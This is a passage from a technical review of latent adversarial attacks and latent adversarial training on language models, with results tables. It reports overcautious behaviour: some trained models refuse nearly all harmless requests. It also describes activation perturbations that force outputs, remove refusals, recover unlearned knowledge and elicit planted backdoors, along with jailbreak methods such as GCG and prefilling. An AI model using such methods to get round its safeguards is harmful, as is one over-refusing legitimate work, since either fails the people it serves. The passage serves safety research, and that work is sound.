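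Schwinn and Geisler's sanity check is to remove the size limit. An unlimited attack on embeddings should succeed nearly every time, so a low success rate points to a fault in the search or the scoring. The success rate also should not fall as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. If it does fall, the search is missing perturbations that work.

A successful attack also needs a comparison with random perturbations of the same norm, at the same layers and token positions. Where the model responds roughly linearly, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically changes J by about 1/64 as much as the gradient direction, and lowers J as often as it raises it. Random perturbations should therefore do almost no damage at a radius where the attack succeeds. If they cause the same failure nearly as often, the radius is so large that almost any perturbation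 of that size breaks the model, and the search has not found a particular weakness.

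## Experiments on single frozen models: forced outputs and hidden abilities

A comparison with random perturbations can show that a search found something unusual, but not what it found. The vector may have triggered a behaviour the model already had, or it may have supplied the output itself, much as a prompt can contain the sentence a model is told to repeat.

### How much text a vector can dictate

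Fort measured how much output a perturbation can force. The prompt and target tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary, so nothing in the model's training made the target likely and the perturbation alone had to produce it. The attack changed the activations of the first *a* tokens, just after the embedding layer, in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The scaling law comes from counting bits. A token's activation vector has d numbers of p bits each. An attacker who controls a fraction f of the dimensions in a tokens therefore controls f·a·d·p bits. A target of t tokens from a vocabulary of size V contains t·log₂V bits. If one perturbation has to produce n different targets after n different prompts, the total is n·t·log₂V. Suppose that fixing one bit of output takes χ bits of input, which Fort calls the attack resistance. The longest target the attacker can force,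 t_max, then satisfies

n · t_max · χ · log₂V = f · a · d · p,

which rearranges to

t_max = κ · f · a / n, with κ = d·p / (χ · log₂V).

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can control through one token's activations. With 16-bit activations and a vocabulary of about 50,000, p and log₂V nearly cancel, so κ is close to d/χ. The argument gives the form of the law, but χ must be measured experimentally. It would be 1 if the model used every input bit perfectly.

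Fort estimated t_max as the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%. On Pythia-1.4B, twelve combinations of a, f and n all fell on the predicted line. The table gives the results for all eight models, and its last column shows how many activation dimensions it took to force one token.

| Model | d | κ | d/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
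| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |

Fort gives a range of 16 to 25 for d/κ, but half of the models fall outside it. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same width and number of parameters, yet κ is almost twice as large for Phi-1.5, so κ must depend on training as well as width. The evidence for the linear dependence on a, f and n is stronger than the evidence that χ is nearly constant.

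At 128 output tokens per attacked token, eight attacked tokens can dictate about 1,000 output tokens, the longest output Fort reports. The attacked tokens don't have to be next to the output. In Pythia-70M, κ stayed the same with up to 100 random tokens in between and was still about 8 with 2,000.

The attack had no norm limit, so a tester can't use the law to predict how much text a perturbation within a given radius can control. Fort lists size-limited perturbations as future work.

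Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing input tokens. Starting at the first position, the search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and kept the best one. It took about 12 replaced tokens to force one output token and 33 to force four, or roughly 8 per output token for the longer targets. The activation attack took 1/24 of one token's activations per output token.

Most of that 200-fold difference arises because an activation vector contains far more bits than a choice of token. Per bit, replacing tokens was 2.6 times as effective, which Fort attributes to the model having been trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors. Better searches could raise either figure, because the token search never goes back to change an earlier choice and the activation search stops after 300 steps.

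*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) found even larger capacities with a similar design. It placed one trainable vector in front of a text and optimised the vector until a frozen model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens. The longest text of random words that met this threshold had 139 tokens for Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's 128, and 792 for Llama-3.1-8B, or about one token for every 5 dimensions. The two experiments' success criteria differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Fort's range doesn't extend to newer models.

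### Answer forcing

If a single vector δ can force a model to output a hundred arbitrary tokens, it can also force a harmful sentence. A 30-token sentence is less than a quarter of the length Fort's attack could force by perturbing the activations of one token in Pythia-1.4B. The harmful output would look like a serious failure, but the same search could have produced a soup recipe or nonsense just as easily. This is answer forcing, where the attack succeeds because the search encodes the desired output in δ.

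Natural text is easier to force than random text, because the model already predicts part of it. Kuratov and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, about twice the limit for random words. On the book passages, the model predicted an average of 1,094 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it. The vector reduced the model's total cross-entropy on a text by a similar amount for books, fan fiction and random words. So the vector adds a roughly fixed amount of information, and predictable text needs less of it per token.

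The fan fiction also helped test whether the gains depended on a model having already seen the text. The models may have trained on the books, which were old, but the fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late for any of the models to have seen it. The average gain for Llama-3.1-8B was 1,072 tokens on the fan fiction, almost the same as on the books. Forcing a model to recite a passage is therefore not evidence that the model had seen it before.

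Forcing a model to produce text also doesn't require it to read its own earlier output. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two trained vectors to make frozen models produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single forward pass. Many different vectors produced the same text, so a tester can't treat the vector a search returns as the model's own representation of that text.

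Forcing an answer word for word does little for an attacker who wants information, because J must already contain the answer. It is more useful to someone who wants another person's system to output a chosen message, as in the retrieval systems Fort describes.

### Ways to rule it out

A universal perturbation has less capacity for each answer because all the prompts share it. By Fort's law, one perturbation can force n answers of t tokens each only if n·t is at most κ·f·a. With κ = 128 and one attacked token, that would cover 25 answers of five tokens each, but not 500. This limit gives much less protection against forcing on multiple-choice tests, because picking one of four options takes only 2 bits. The same vector controls about 2,000 output bits, enough in principle for 1,000 such answers. Fort tested only up to eight prompts at once, so this is a long extrapolation, but it shows that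 the universality of an attack like that of Che and colleagues doesn't by itself rule out forcing.

Testing the perturbation on new questions is a stronger check. The search never had access to their answers, so δ can't contain them. The perturbation can still contain something general, such as a push towards compliance, which is usually what the tester wants to detect.

The tester can also choose a short target that leaves out the answer, such as an opening phrase of agreement, and judge only the text that follows, which the model has to supply itself. The tester needs an answer key to check that text, because a model that has started to agree may make something up.

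Comparing against random perturbations of equal norm doesn't detect answer forcing. A random vector won't make a model write a hundred chosen tokens, so forced text passes this control easily. A better test is to run the same search on a similar model that never learned the information. If the search also succeeds on that model, the answer came from the perturbation δ.

### Recovering knowledge that training had removed

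Schwinn and colleagues used several of these safeguards in *Soft Prompt Threats*. Their attack leaves the question's embeddings unchanged and appends 1 to 20 optimised vectors, because changing the question directly risked overfitting and worse text. They chose sign steps, which proved more stable than plain gradient descent, steps scaled by the gradient's Euclidean norm, momentum or Adam. They imposed no size limit.

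A universal attack for harmful requests was optimised on 130 examples and tested on the rest of the dataset. After 50 iterations of fine-tuning, Llama 2 responded to 88.8% of the unseen requests without refusal phrases. The attack matched this after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90. The attack's vectors were never optimised on these requests, so they can't have contained the answers and must have weakened refusal more generally. However, searching for refusal phrases can't show whether the answers were accurate or useful.

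The unlearning experiment comes closer to testing for hidden knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, and gave each question a target response that agreed to answer but didn't reveal the answer. They counted a question as solved if the right keyword appeared in any of the responses collected for it. One version of the attack also decoded text from intermediate layers, in case the information was present inside the model but missing from its output.

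| Method | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Unlearned model, ordinary prompt | 3.6% |
| Best attack, final layer only | 25.5% |
| 100 random samples per question, no attack | 27.8% |
| Best attack on unseen questions | 28.6% |
| Best attack, several layers | 30.9% |
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 34.5% |
| Attack combined with random sampling | 38.2% |

The attack raised the score from 3.6% to 30.9%, almost to the level of the original model. Answer forcing is an unlikely explanation, since the targets left out the answers and the attack did nearly as well on unseen questions. Using 20 vectors instead of one also lowered the success rate in every version of the attack, although more vectors should have helped if they had been storing answers.

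The comparison with the original model unfairly favors the attack, which had many attempts at each question while the original model had one. Repeated sampling without perturbation solved 27.8% of the questions, more than the best attack on the final layer alone. Sampling and the best attack overall differed by about two questions out of 55. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning left knowledge in the model, but much weaker evidence that finding it required a gradient attack.

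A second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Schwinn and colleagues taught these to Llama 2 and then used two methods to make it forget 1% of them. They scored the model's responses with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with the correct answer. With ordinary prompts the score was 0.28 for one method and 0.26 for the other. Under attack it was at least 0.49, and it reached 0.52 on unseen questions.

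Because the facts were invented, general knowledge is less likely to explain the result. But the target was always "Sure, the answer is", and a response that starts this way may share more words with the reference answer even if its facts are wrong. Attacking a Llama 2 model that had never seen the invented facts would show how much of the rise comes from phrasing. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether asking for an affirmative opening leads to more made-up answers.

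### Searching without a target

Another way to avoid writing the answer into δ is to have no target at all. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for a vector that changes a model's later activations as much as possible, then read what the model writes. They add the same vector to the residual stream at every token. Using δ for the vector and R for its norm, the problem is

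maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(δ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ = R.

Here Zᵢₜ(δ) is the activation vector at a later layer for token t of prompt i, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same vector without the perturbation. With p = q = 2 and a single prompt, the objective is the Euclidean length of the total change. Increasing p to 4 favours perturbations that change a few tokens a lot. By default, Mack and Turner add δ at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end.

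The model's answers hardly change when R is too small and become gibberish when it is too large. For most prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave fluent but different answers. They ran the search from many random starting points, usually requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. Local maxima, a nuisance in an ordinary attack, are useful here because each may correspond to a different behaviour.

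A commenter suggested skipping the search and computing δ directly from how the later activations respond to tiny changes. Mack had already tried an equivalent method on a small model, using the leading directions of curvature around δ = 0, but these directions had no interesting effect at any norm. The behaviours seem to appear only at some distance from the model's ordinary state, where first-order estimates no longer hold.

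To test whether the method finds hidden behaviours, Mack and Turner planted two in both a base and a chat version of Qwen-1.8B. The models solved simple arithmetic problems normally, except that one pair of numbers made them declare a love of cheese and another made them repeat a hostile phrase. The search produced 100 vectors for each model from a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors brought out the hostile phrase and two brought out the love of cheese. In the chat model, two brought out the hostile phrase and one brought out the love of cheese.

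The search used no information about the planted phrases, so it can't have encoded them in δ. But if one vector in a hundred triggers the behaviour, 32 independent vectors would all miss it almost three times out of four. Someone also has to recognise the behaviour among other odd outputs. Some vectors made the model mix its arithmetic with botany, chemistry or a detective story, and one made it praise an unnamed product. When a commenter asked how to tell a planted behaviour from an unrelated oddity, Mack agreed that the question mattered and suggested searching for a prompt that produces similar activations.

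A third planted behaviour made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working for one pair of numbers. Mack and Turner tried many settings but never found a vector that brought this out, so their search missed a failure known to exist. A subtle error in reasoning like this is also closer to what a tester would worry about than a sudden change of topic.

The refusal experiment used Qwen-14B-Chat and one dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Most of the 32 vectors only made the model reword its refusal. Two made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it comply with the real request. The two that produced compliance also worked on other dangerous requests in long conversations, though the model sometimes drifted into fiction or simulation. Subtracting either of these vectors, instead of adding it, made the model refuse some harmless requests.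 These results suggest that the vectors act on a mechanism that helps determine whether the model refuses.

The most convincing evidence of a hidden ability comes from arithmetic. Qwen-1.8B solved only 11% of problems when the prompt called for an immediate answer. Seven of 32 vectors, each optimised on one problem, made the model write out its reasoning, and with one of them it solved 63% of problems with other numbers. A fixed vector can't contain the answers to problems it wasn't optimised on, so the model must have been doing the arithmetic.

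### The dispute over random vectors

Mack and Turner report that, at the norm where optimised vectors work, random vectors usually only reword the normal answer, and that no other norm seems to make them useful. They call this a subjective impression, although their notebooks include random vectors of the same norm for readers to check. This passage of their post was cited in reply to a commenter who expected random vectors to produce similar behaviours if they were long enough, which would make the optimisation unnecessary. The comparison supports their method, but without counts it doesn't settle whether the optimisation is needed.

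Another commenter objected that the vectors may push the model into states that no input produces. In that case, the results would show what the network can be made to do with an added component, not how it works now. A commenter from the project partly agreed, noting that optimising an embedded prompt for a particular fact can make even a randomly initialised network output that fact. The project's method doesn't optimise for any particular output, though, and it found behaviours that the researchers had deliberately taught the model. This is good evidence for the planted behaviours, but it doesn't show that the other outputs were natural.

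### Later replications

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024) repeated part of the work on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in four days. Its two authors, who describe themselves as newcomers to the field, trained 128 vectors on the same dangerous request. Some vectors removed refusals, although the model often responded by listing unlikely meanings of the request. Subtracting such a vector made the model refuse harmless requests, as in the original work. Other vectors made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese, or respond to any question like a crisis hotline. The authors didn't find the vector for one of the two fantasy games and didn't try planted behaviours.

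Their sweep of R shows how narrow the useful range can be. Coherence started to fall above 0.55, and the output was mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. They settled on 0.75. Mack and Turner had suggested values from 0.1 to 10, so a tester who tries only a few widely spaced values could easily miss the range that works for a particular model.

A second follow-up, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), started with one vector from this method and generated hundreds of others that had similar effects, all at right angles to each other. Counting orthogonal vectors is therefore a poor way to count distinct behaviours. The squared cosines between 800 orthogonal vectors and any single direction add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine is no more than about 0.035, and the vectors can't all point mostly along one "write code" direction. Mack had seen a milder version of this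 with the two vectors that removed refusals. They were orthogonal where they entered the model, but the changes they caused at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52, or 0.87 at the tokens just before the answer.

A tester looking for a specific failure can go back to a targeted search. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector optimised on one example can reduce refusals across many inputs. It also notes that the untargeted method may find behaviours nobody thought to look for, but is not guaranteed to find a particular one.

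### When a higher score brings no more evidence

All of these searches raise a score computed by the model under attack. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) tests whether such a score predicts success by an outside measure. Its attacks change pixels rather than internal states, but the problem is the same.

Yang and Zhou attacked contrastive encoders, networks that turn images and captions into vectors and produce similar vectors for matching pairs. The attack changed an image within a max-norm limit to make its vector more similar to that of a chosen target word. To check whether the changed image resembled the target, they showed it to ResNet-50, a separately trained classifier. They measured how far ResNet-50's score for the target class rose relative to other classes, then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes. For comparison, blending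 an image half and half with a real picture of the target scored about 5.4 on this measure.

The table compares their standard attack, which takes 20 steps with Adam, with 100 steps of PGD. FARE and TeCoA are versions of the CLIP encoder that other researchers fine-tuned to resist attacks. The pixel limits are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Encoder | Pixel limit | Similarity, 20 steps | Similarity, PGD | Outside evidence, 20 steps | Outside evidence, PGD |
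|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| FARE | 16 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| FARE | 64 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 3.38 | 2.99 |
| TeCoA | 16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 3.16 | 3.46 |
| TeCoA | 64 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 5.02 | 4.59 |

PGD reached a higher similarity in all six cases, but the outside evidence rose in only one. An attack can therefore be stronger by the encoder's own measure without being stronger by an independent one. The table doesn't show that extra steps do harm, because some of the differences in evidence are small and the attacks differ in their optimiser as well as their step count.

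The score was more informative within some encoders than between them. In the main experiments, for FARE and TeCoA, images whose similarity rose more also tended to show more outside evidence, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. Across six encoders, average similarity didn't predict average evidence. Ranking the models by score alone would have put CLIP first for successful attacks, although its altered images had little effect on the classifier's output.

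Schwinn and colleagues found a similar relationship within a single language model. When they attacked Llama 2 with a universal perturbation, lower attack loss was associated with more toxic responses. This supports using J to guide a search on one model, but not comparing J between models.

Researchers can't apply Yang and Zhou's check directly to a latent attack, because a perturbation of one model's activations generally isn't meaningful in another model. They have to get outside evidence from the output instead, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or having a judge read the whole response.

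## Training experiments: what changes when a model is trained against these perturbations

Training experiments can test whether the weaknesses that a latent attack finds are related to failures on real inputs. Developers can train a model to behave well while a latent attack perturbs it, then attack the trained model through its prompt with methods not used in training. If these prompt attacks succeed less often than before, the weaknesses and failures are probably related. If only the latent attack gets weaker, the training may have fixed the model's behavior in internal states that no prompt produces.

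Prompt attacks can also become less effective after this training for simpler reasons. Activation noise in any direction might make the model more robust, the extra refusal training might account for the whole effect, or the model might now refuse almost every request. An experiment's comparison models determine how many of these explanations it can rule out.

### The two loops

Latent adversarial training (LAT) turns the two nested problems of Mądry and colleagues into alternating loops. The inner loop is the familiar attack on fixed weights. In the outer loop, δ stays fixed while an ordinary optimiser changes the weights so that the model gives the right output despite δ. The search then starts again on new prompts. With θ for the weights and L for the loss on the right output y, Casper and colleagues write the whole problem as

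minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with the maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding δ fixed in the outer loop for a small update, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. If the inner loop has found the unique worst δ, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the same as the gradient with δ held fixed. If the inner loop stops short, the update lowers the loss at the δ it found but may not lower the worst-case loss.

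Developers reuse each δ for several updates to save compute. Duddu and He take 8 attack steps and then 2 weight updates, and repeat this 60 times. Merzouk and colleagues and Assogba and colleagues take 16 attack steps and then 4 updates, so by the last update the weights have changed three times since δ was found. Even so, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that 8 attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation in LAT.

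The outer loop usually needs a further term to keep the model useful. With c for the refusal and r for the harmful answer, Sheshadri and colleagues minimise

−log P(c | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(r | f(x) + δ)) + B,

where B is a loss on harmless conversations, computed without any perturbation. They tried two versions of B. One continues ordinary training on good answers, and the other penalises the model when its next-token probabilities drift away from those of the original model. The drift penalty generally preserved performance better.

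A model can also learn to resist a latent attack without changing its behavior on any input. In the earlier worked example, the margin was 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 5 at the state (1, 1), and an attack of radius 0.5 lowered it from 2 to −0.5. Suppose training doubles the activations to (2, 2) and halves the weights to 1.5 and 2. Without an attack, the margin is still 2, but the length of the weight vector falls from 5 to 2.5, so the same attack lowers the margin by only 1.25, to 0.75. The attack now fails even though the network computes the same function as before. Success against the attack used in training is therefore poor evidence of improvement, so the experiments below rely mostly on other attacks.

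### Random perturbations as a control

Researchers first used latent adversarial training (LAT) on image classifiers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did so in 2018 at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and Park and Lee worked on smaller networks in 2021. According to Casper and colleagues, earlier researchers used LAT because it took little compute to make classifiers resist small changes to pixels, and the classifiers lost less accuracy on ordinary images.

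Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT also protects against failures that never appear in training. In each experiment, they planted trojans in a network, then fine-tuned copies of it on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: PGD attacks on the input (or on the embeddings, for text), latent attacks, or random latent perturbations with the same norm as the latent attacks. The random perturbations show how much of the benefit comes from simply disturbing the activations.

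Models were trained with several perturbation radii, and many checkpoints were saved. Each checkpoint's performance on ordinary data was then plotted against its performance under attack. The Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures. A larger area under the frontier means better trade-offs overall.

The image experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier with eight trojans. A small patch pasted into the picture triggered four of them, and a natural feature already in some pictures triggered the other four. The tests also included 18 kinds of image attack not used to train any of the networks. LAT produced every checkpoint on the frontiers, so training with pixel attacks or random perturbations never gave a better trade-off.

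| Task | Test | LAT's improvement in area, relative to input or embedding training |
|---|---|---|
| Images | New attacks | 68% greater |
| Images | Patch trojans | 68% greater |
| Images | Natural-feature trojans | 1.5% greater |
| Text classification | Attacks written by people | 1.1% greater |
| Text classification | Trojans | 1.0% greater |

These percentages compare areas, so 68% doesn't mean 68% more images survived an attack. The gap on new attacks is large partly because pixel training left most checkpoints more vulnerable to those attacks than the network had been before.

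The image result is also weak evidence about hidden circuits. Casper and colleagues hypothesise that latent attacks work by activating circuitry that causes failures, but in this experiment they perturbed the activations after the last residual block, where only an averaging step and one linear layer remain. An attack there can push an image's features towards another label, but there is no later circuitry for it to activate. Training against it mostly teaches the model to keep a wider margin between the right label and the others. This is useful, and it might explain the gains without hidden behaviours playing a part.

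The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of injuries to people. Each of its eight trojans was a mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data, and LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24. LAT helped mainly where the classifier balanced ordinary and robust performance. Elsewhere on the trade-off frontier, the other two methods sometimes did better. Because the gains were near 1%, the choice of layer could matter as much as the method. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by looking for good ordinary and robust performance, whereas embedding training has no layer to choose.

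### Trojans that training made stronger

The text-generation experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and two datasets. Casper and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with eight trojans, each a keyword that the model learned to answer with nonsense. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable examples under the three kinds of perturbation, with LAT applied at layer 4. A rise in the loss on the undesirable text or the nonsense strings meant that the model was forgetting them.

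On the Anthropic-HH dataset, which pairs preferred with rejected chat answers, the losses on the two kinds of answer rose and fell together under every method, probably because the answers were too similar for training to separate them. On BeaverTails, which labels answers as harmless or harmful, LAT balanced forgetting harmful answers and keeping harmless ones better than embedding training did.

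LAT removed the trojans better than embedding training when the fine-tuning data came from Anthropic-HH, but embedding training did better with BeaverTails. The trojans were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data or from how the training settings interacted with it.

In some runs, fine-tuning on data without trojans still lowered the loss on the nonsense strings, which means the trojan became more entrenched. This happened under all three methods, including random perturbations, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause. A developer who doesn't know the keyword may see every measure they can check improve while the hidden behaviour gets stronger.

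These attacks were untargeted, so their objective did not favour perturbations that elicit a particular nonsense string. Casper and colleagues left targeted attacks to later work.

### Targeted attacks and jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues applied that idea using the four-layer attack described earlier. They compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version with extra refusal training, and a version that was also trained against attacks on the embeddings and the four hidden layers.

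The table gives the success rates of six attacks that alter the prompt or the start of the answer. A prefilling attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until the attack succeeds. AutoPrompt and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) use gradients to choose tokens that weaken refusal. The many-shot attack puts many examples of compliance before the request and adds a GCG string.

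| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the drop under prefilling, 35 of the 42 percentage points. The perturbations then halved what was left. The clearest sign that the perturbations helped comes from PAIR, an attack that refusal training by itself had made more successful. These results are averages over three training runs, and the language model that judged the answers was fallible. The team estimates that, in some cases, most of the answers it marked as harmful may have been harmless.

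The extra improvement on Llama 3 can't be credited to LAT alone. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train a Llama 3 model against embedding attacks alone, so the last column shows the combined effect of training against embedding and hidden-layer attacks. They did train Llama 2 this way, and even without LAT, attack success rates fell from 27.7% to 4.3% for prefilling, from 16.8% to 1.9% for GCG, and from 20.8% to zero for the many-shot attack. That left little for LAT to improve, though the combined method still had the best average.

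Aiming the attack at a bad output did matter. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 experiment with an attack that only pushed the model away from refusing. Against most attacks, the resulting model was about as robust as the one trained with the targeted attack, or slightly less so, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both attacks try to get the model started on a compliant answer, as the targeted perturbations do.

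The strongest practical argument for these methods is that they use far less compute than R2D2, a defence that trains on adversarial text found by GCG. Counted in forward and backward passes, refusal training with embedding attacks used 9 times as much compute as refusal training alone, and adding hidden-layer attacks did not change that figure. R2D2 used 6,558 times as much as refusal training alone, or about 730 times as much as LAT. In hours of processor time the gap between R2D2 and LAT was closer to 36-fold, because the count of passes ignores how many can run in parallel. On Llama 2, LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure.

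The team still jailbroke the trained Llama 3 model with manually written prompts, for instance by wrapping a request for a weapon recipe in a question about twentieth-century history. Mishra and colleagues had already shown that LAT doesn't protect such a model against steering.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The backdoor experiment isolates the effect of LAT better. It used five language models in which other researchers had planted triggers that make the model comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 1,024 steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, both with and without latent attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The training never used the triggers. The attack pushed the model to prefer the harmful answer in each pair, and training then updated the weights to make it prefer the harmless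 one.

A reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows four of the five models' average scores on prompts that contained the trigger.

| Trigger | Original | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

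On the fifth model, whose trigger is the name of a house plant, DPO made the backdoor stronger and left the score at −12.7. In a second round, the team added approximate triggers that a competition entrant had worked out. DPO still scored −12.7 on that model, while DPO with LAT scored 2.4.

These gains are large, and LAT is the only stated difference between the last two columns. The experiment has no random-perturbation control, but random noise would need a large effect to explain the 11-point rise on the first backdoor. The latent attack evidently elicited behaviour that the triggers also elicit, without being given a trigger.

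The training didn't always remove the trojan completely. After the same training, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it. The task was also easier than finding an arbitrary trojan, because Sheshadri and colleagues knew that the hidden behaviour was harmful compliance and had plenty of harmful text to use as targets for the attack. The nonsense strings used by Casper and colleagues, by contrast, had no connection to the attack's objective. LAT usually lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

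### Forgetting and relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT when training models to forget. Under the forgetting attack described earlier, they trained a model to give the original Harry Potter text a low probability and the rewritten version a high one. They measured how familiar the model seemed with the books when the prompt contained a summary of them. The score fell from 0.116 without LAT to 0.039 with it, compared with 0.575 for the original model. MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

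A harder test used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. After the unlearning, an attacker fine-tuned the model on a single batch of two relevant examples, repeated up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model's score and the original's when the unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT.

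The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that LAT slowed relearning. A model that starts from a lower score has a larger gap to close, so the same gain is a smaller share of that gap. The table shows this for two of the comparisons. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on text it should forget, and RMU scrambles its activations on such text.

| Method and subject | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
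|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| With LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cyber | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| With LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

In both cases the model with LAT regained at least as many points as the one without. It still ended lower, which is what matters to a defender, but that advantage came from deeper unlearning at the start. LAT can't have removed all of the knowledge, because much of it could be recovered from two examples.

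### Embedding attacks, latent attacks and the direction of δ

He and colleagues make the comparison missing from the Llama 3 experiment, but on classifiers instead of text generators. They trained three models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them by adding a string of tokens found with GCG. The table gives the attack's success rates.

| Model | No defence | R2D2 | Embedding attacks | LAT |
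|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% |

LAT had the lowest rate on every model, but it updated all the weights, while embedding training updated less than 1% of them. In a fair test, both methods would train the same weights. The three models come from different families, so the falling rate in the last column doesn't show that LAT works better on larger models.

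Another experiment by He and colleagues bears on whether the direction of δ matters. To save compute, they searched for δ on a copy of Pythia-1.4B with some neurons removed, then used that δ to train a small correction module in the full model, with the same film reviews. When they searched on the whole model instead, GCG later succeeded 26% of the time. The rate was 33% when the copy lacked a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, chosen for having little effect on the loss. When they removed the same number at random, it was 95%, hardly better than with no defence.

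The limit on δ was the same in all three cases, but the badly pruned copy's gradients pointed the search in directions that had little effect on the full model. For training to work, the search therefore has to find a perturbation that damages the model, not just one of the permitted size. This agrees with the random control on ImageNet. The inner loop's settings also matter, because a step size that is too small could make training ineffective in the same way as a bad surrogate.

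### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything passes every jailbreak test, so researchers also need to measure how often models comply with harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their LAT models complied with at least 96% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, but compliance was much lower in later measurements.

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tested LAT as a baseline for their own method. LAT cut Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.4% to 7.7%. The LAT-trained model also refused 99.6% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Its first-turn score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, fell from 6.9 to 2.4, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 5.9 for their Llama 2 model with LAT.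 The two teams may have used different prompts, graders or trained weights. The side effects of LAT vary too much to be estimated from one team's figures.

Le and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses no harmful requests in training. It applies LAT to 66 statements about personality, training the model to agree or disagree with each one under perturbation. Merzouk and colleagues refined this by keeping only undesirable statements. On Qwen3-8B, their method brought the success rates of most jailbreaks close to zero within 30 training rounds. The trained model refused 66% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for a model trained with standard LAT to a similar level of robustness.

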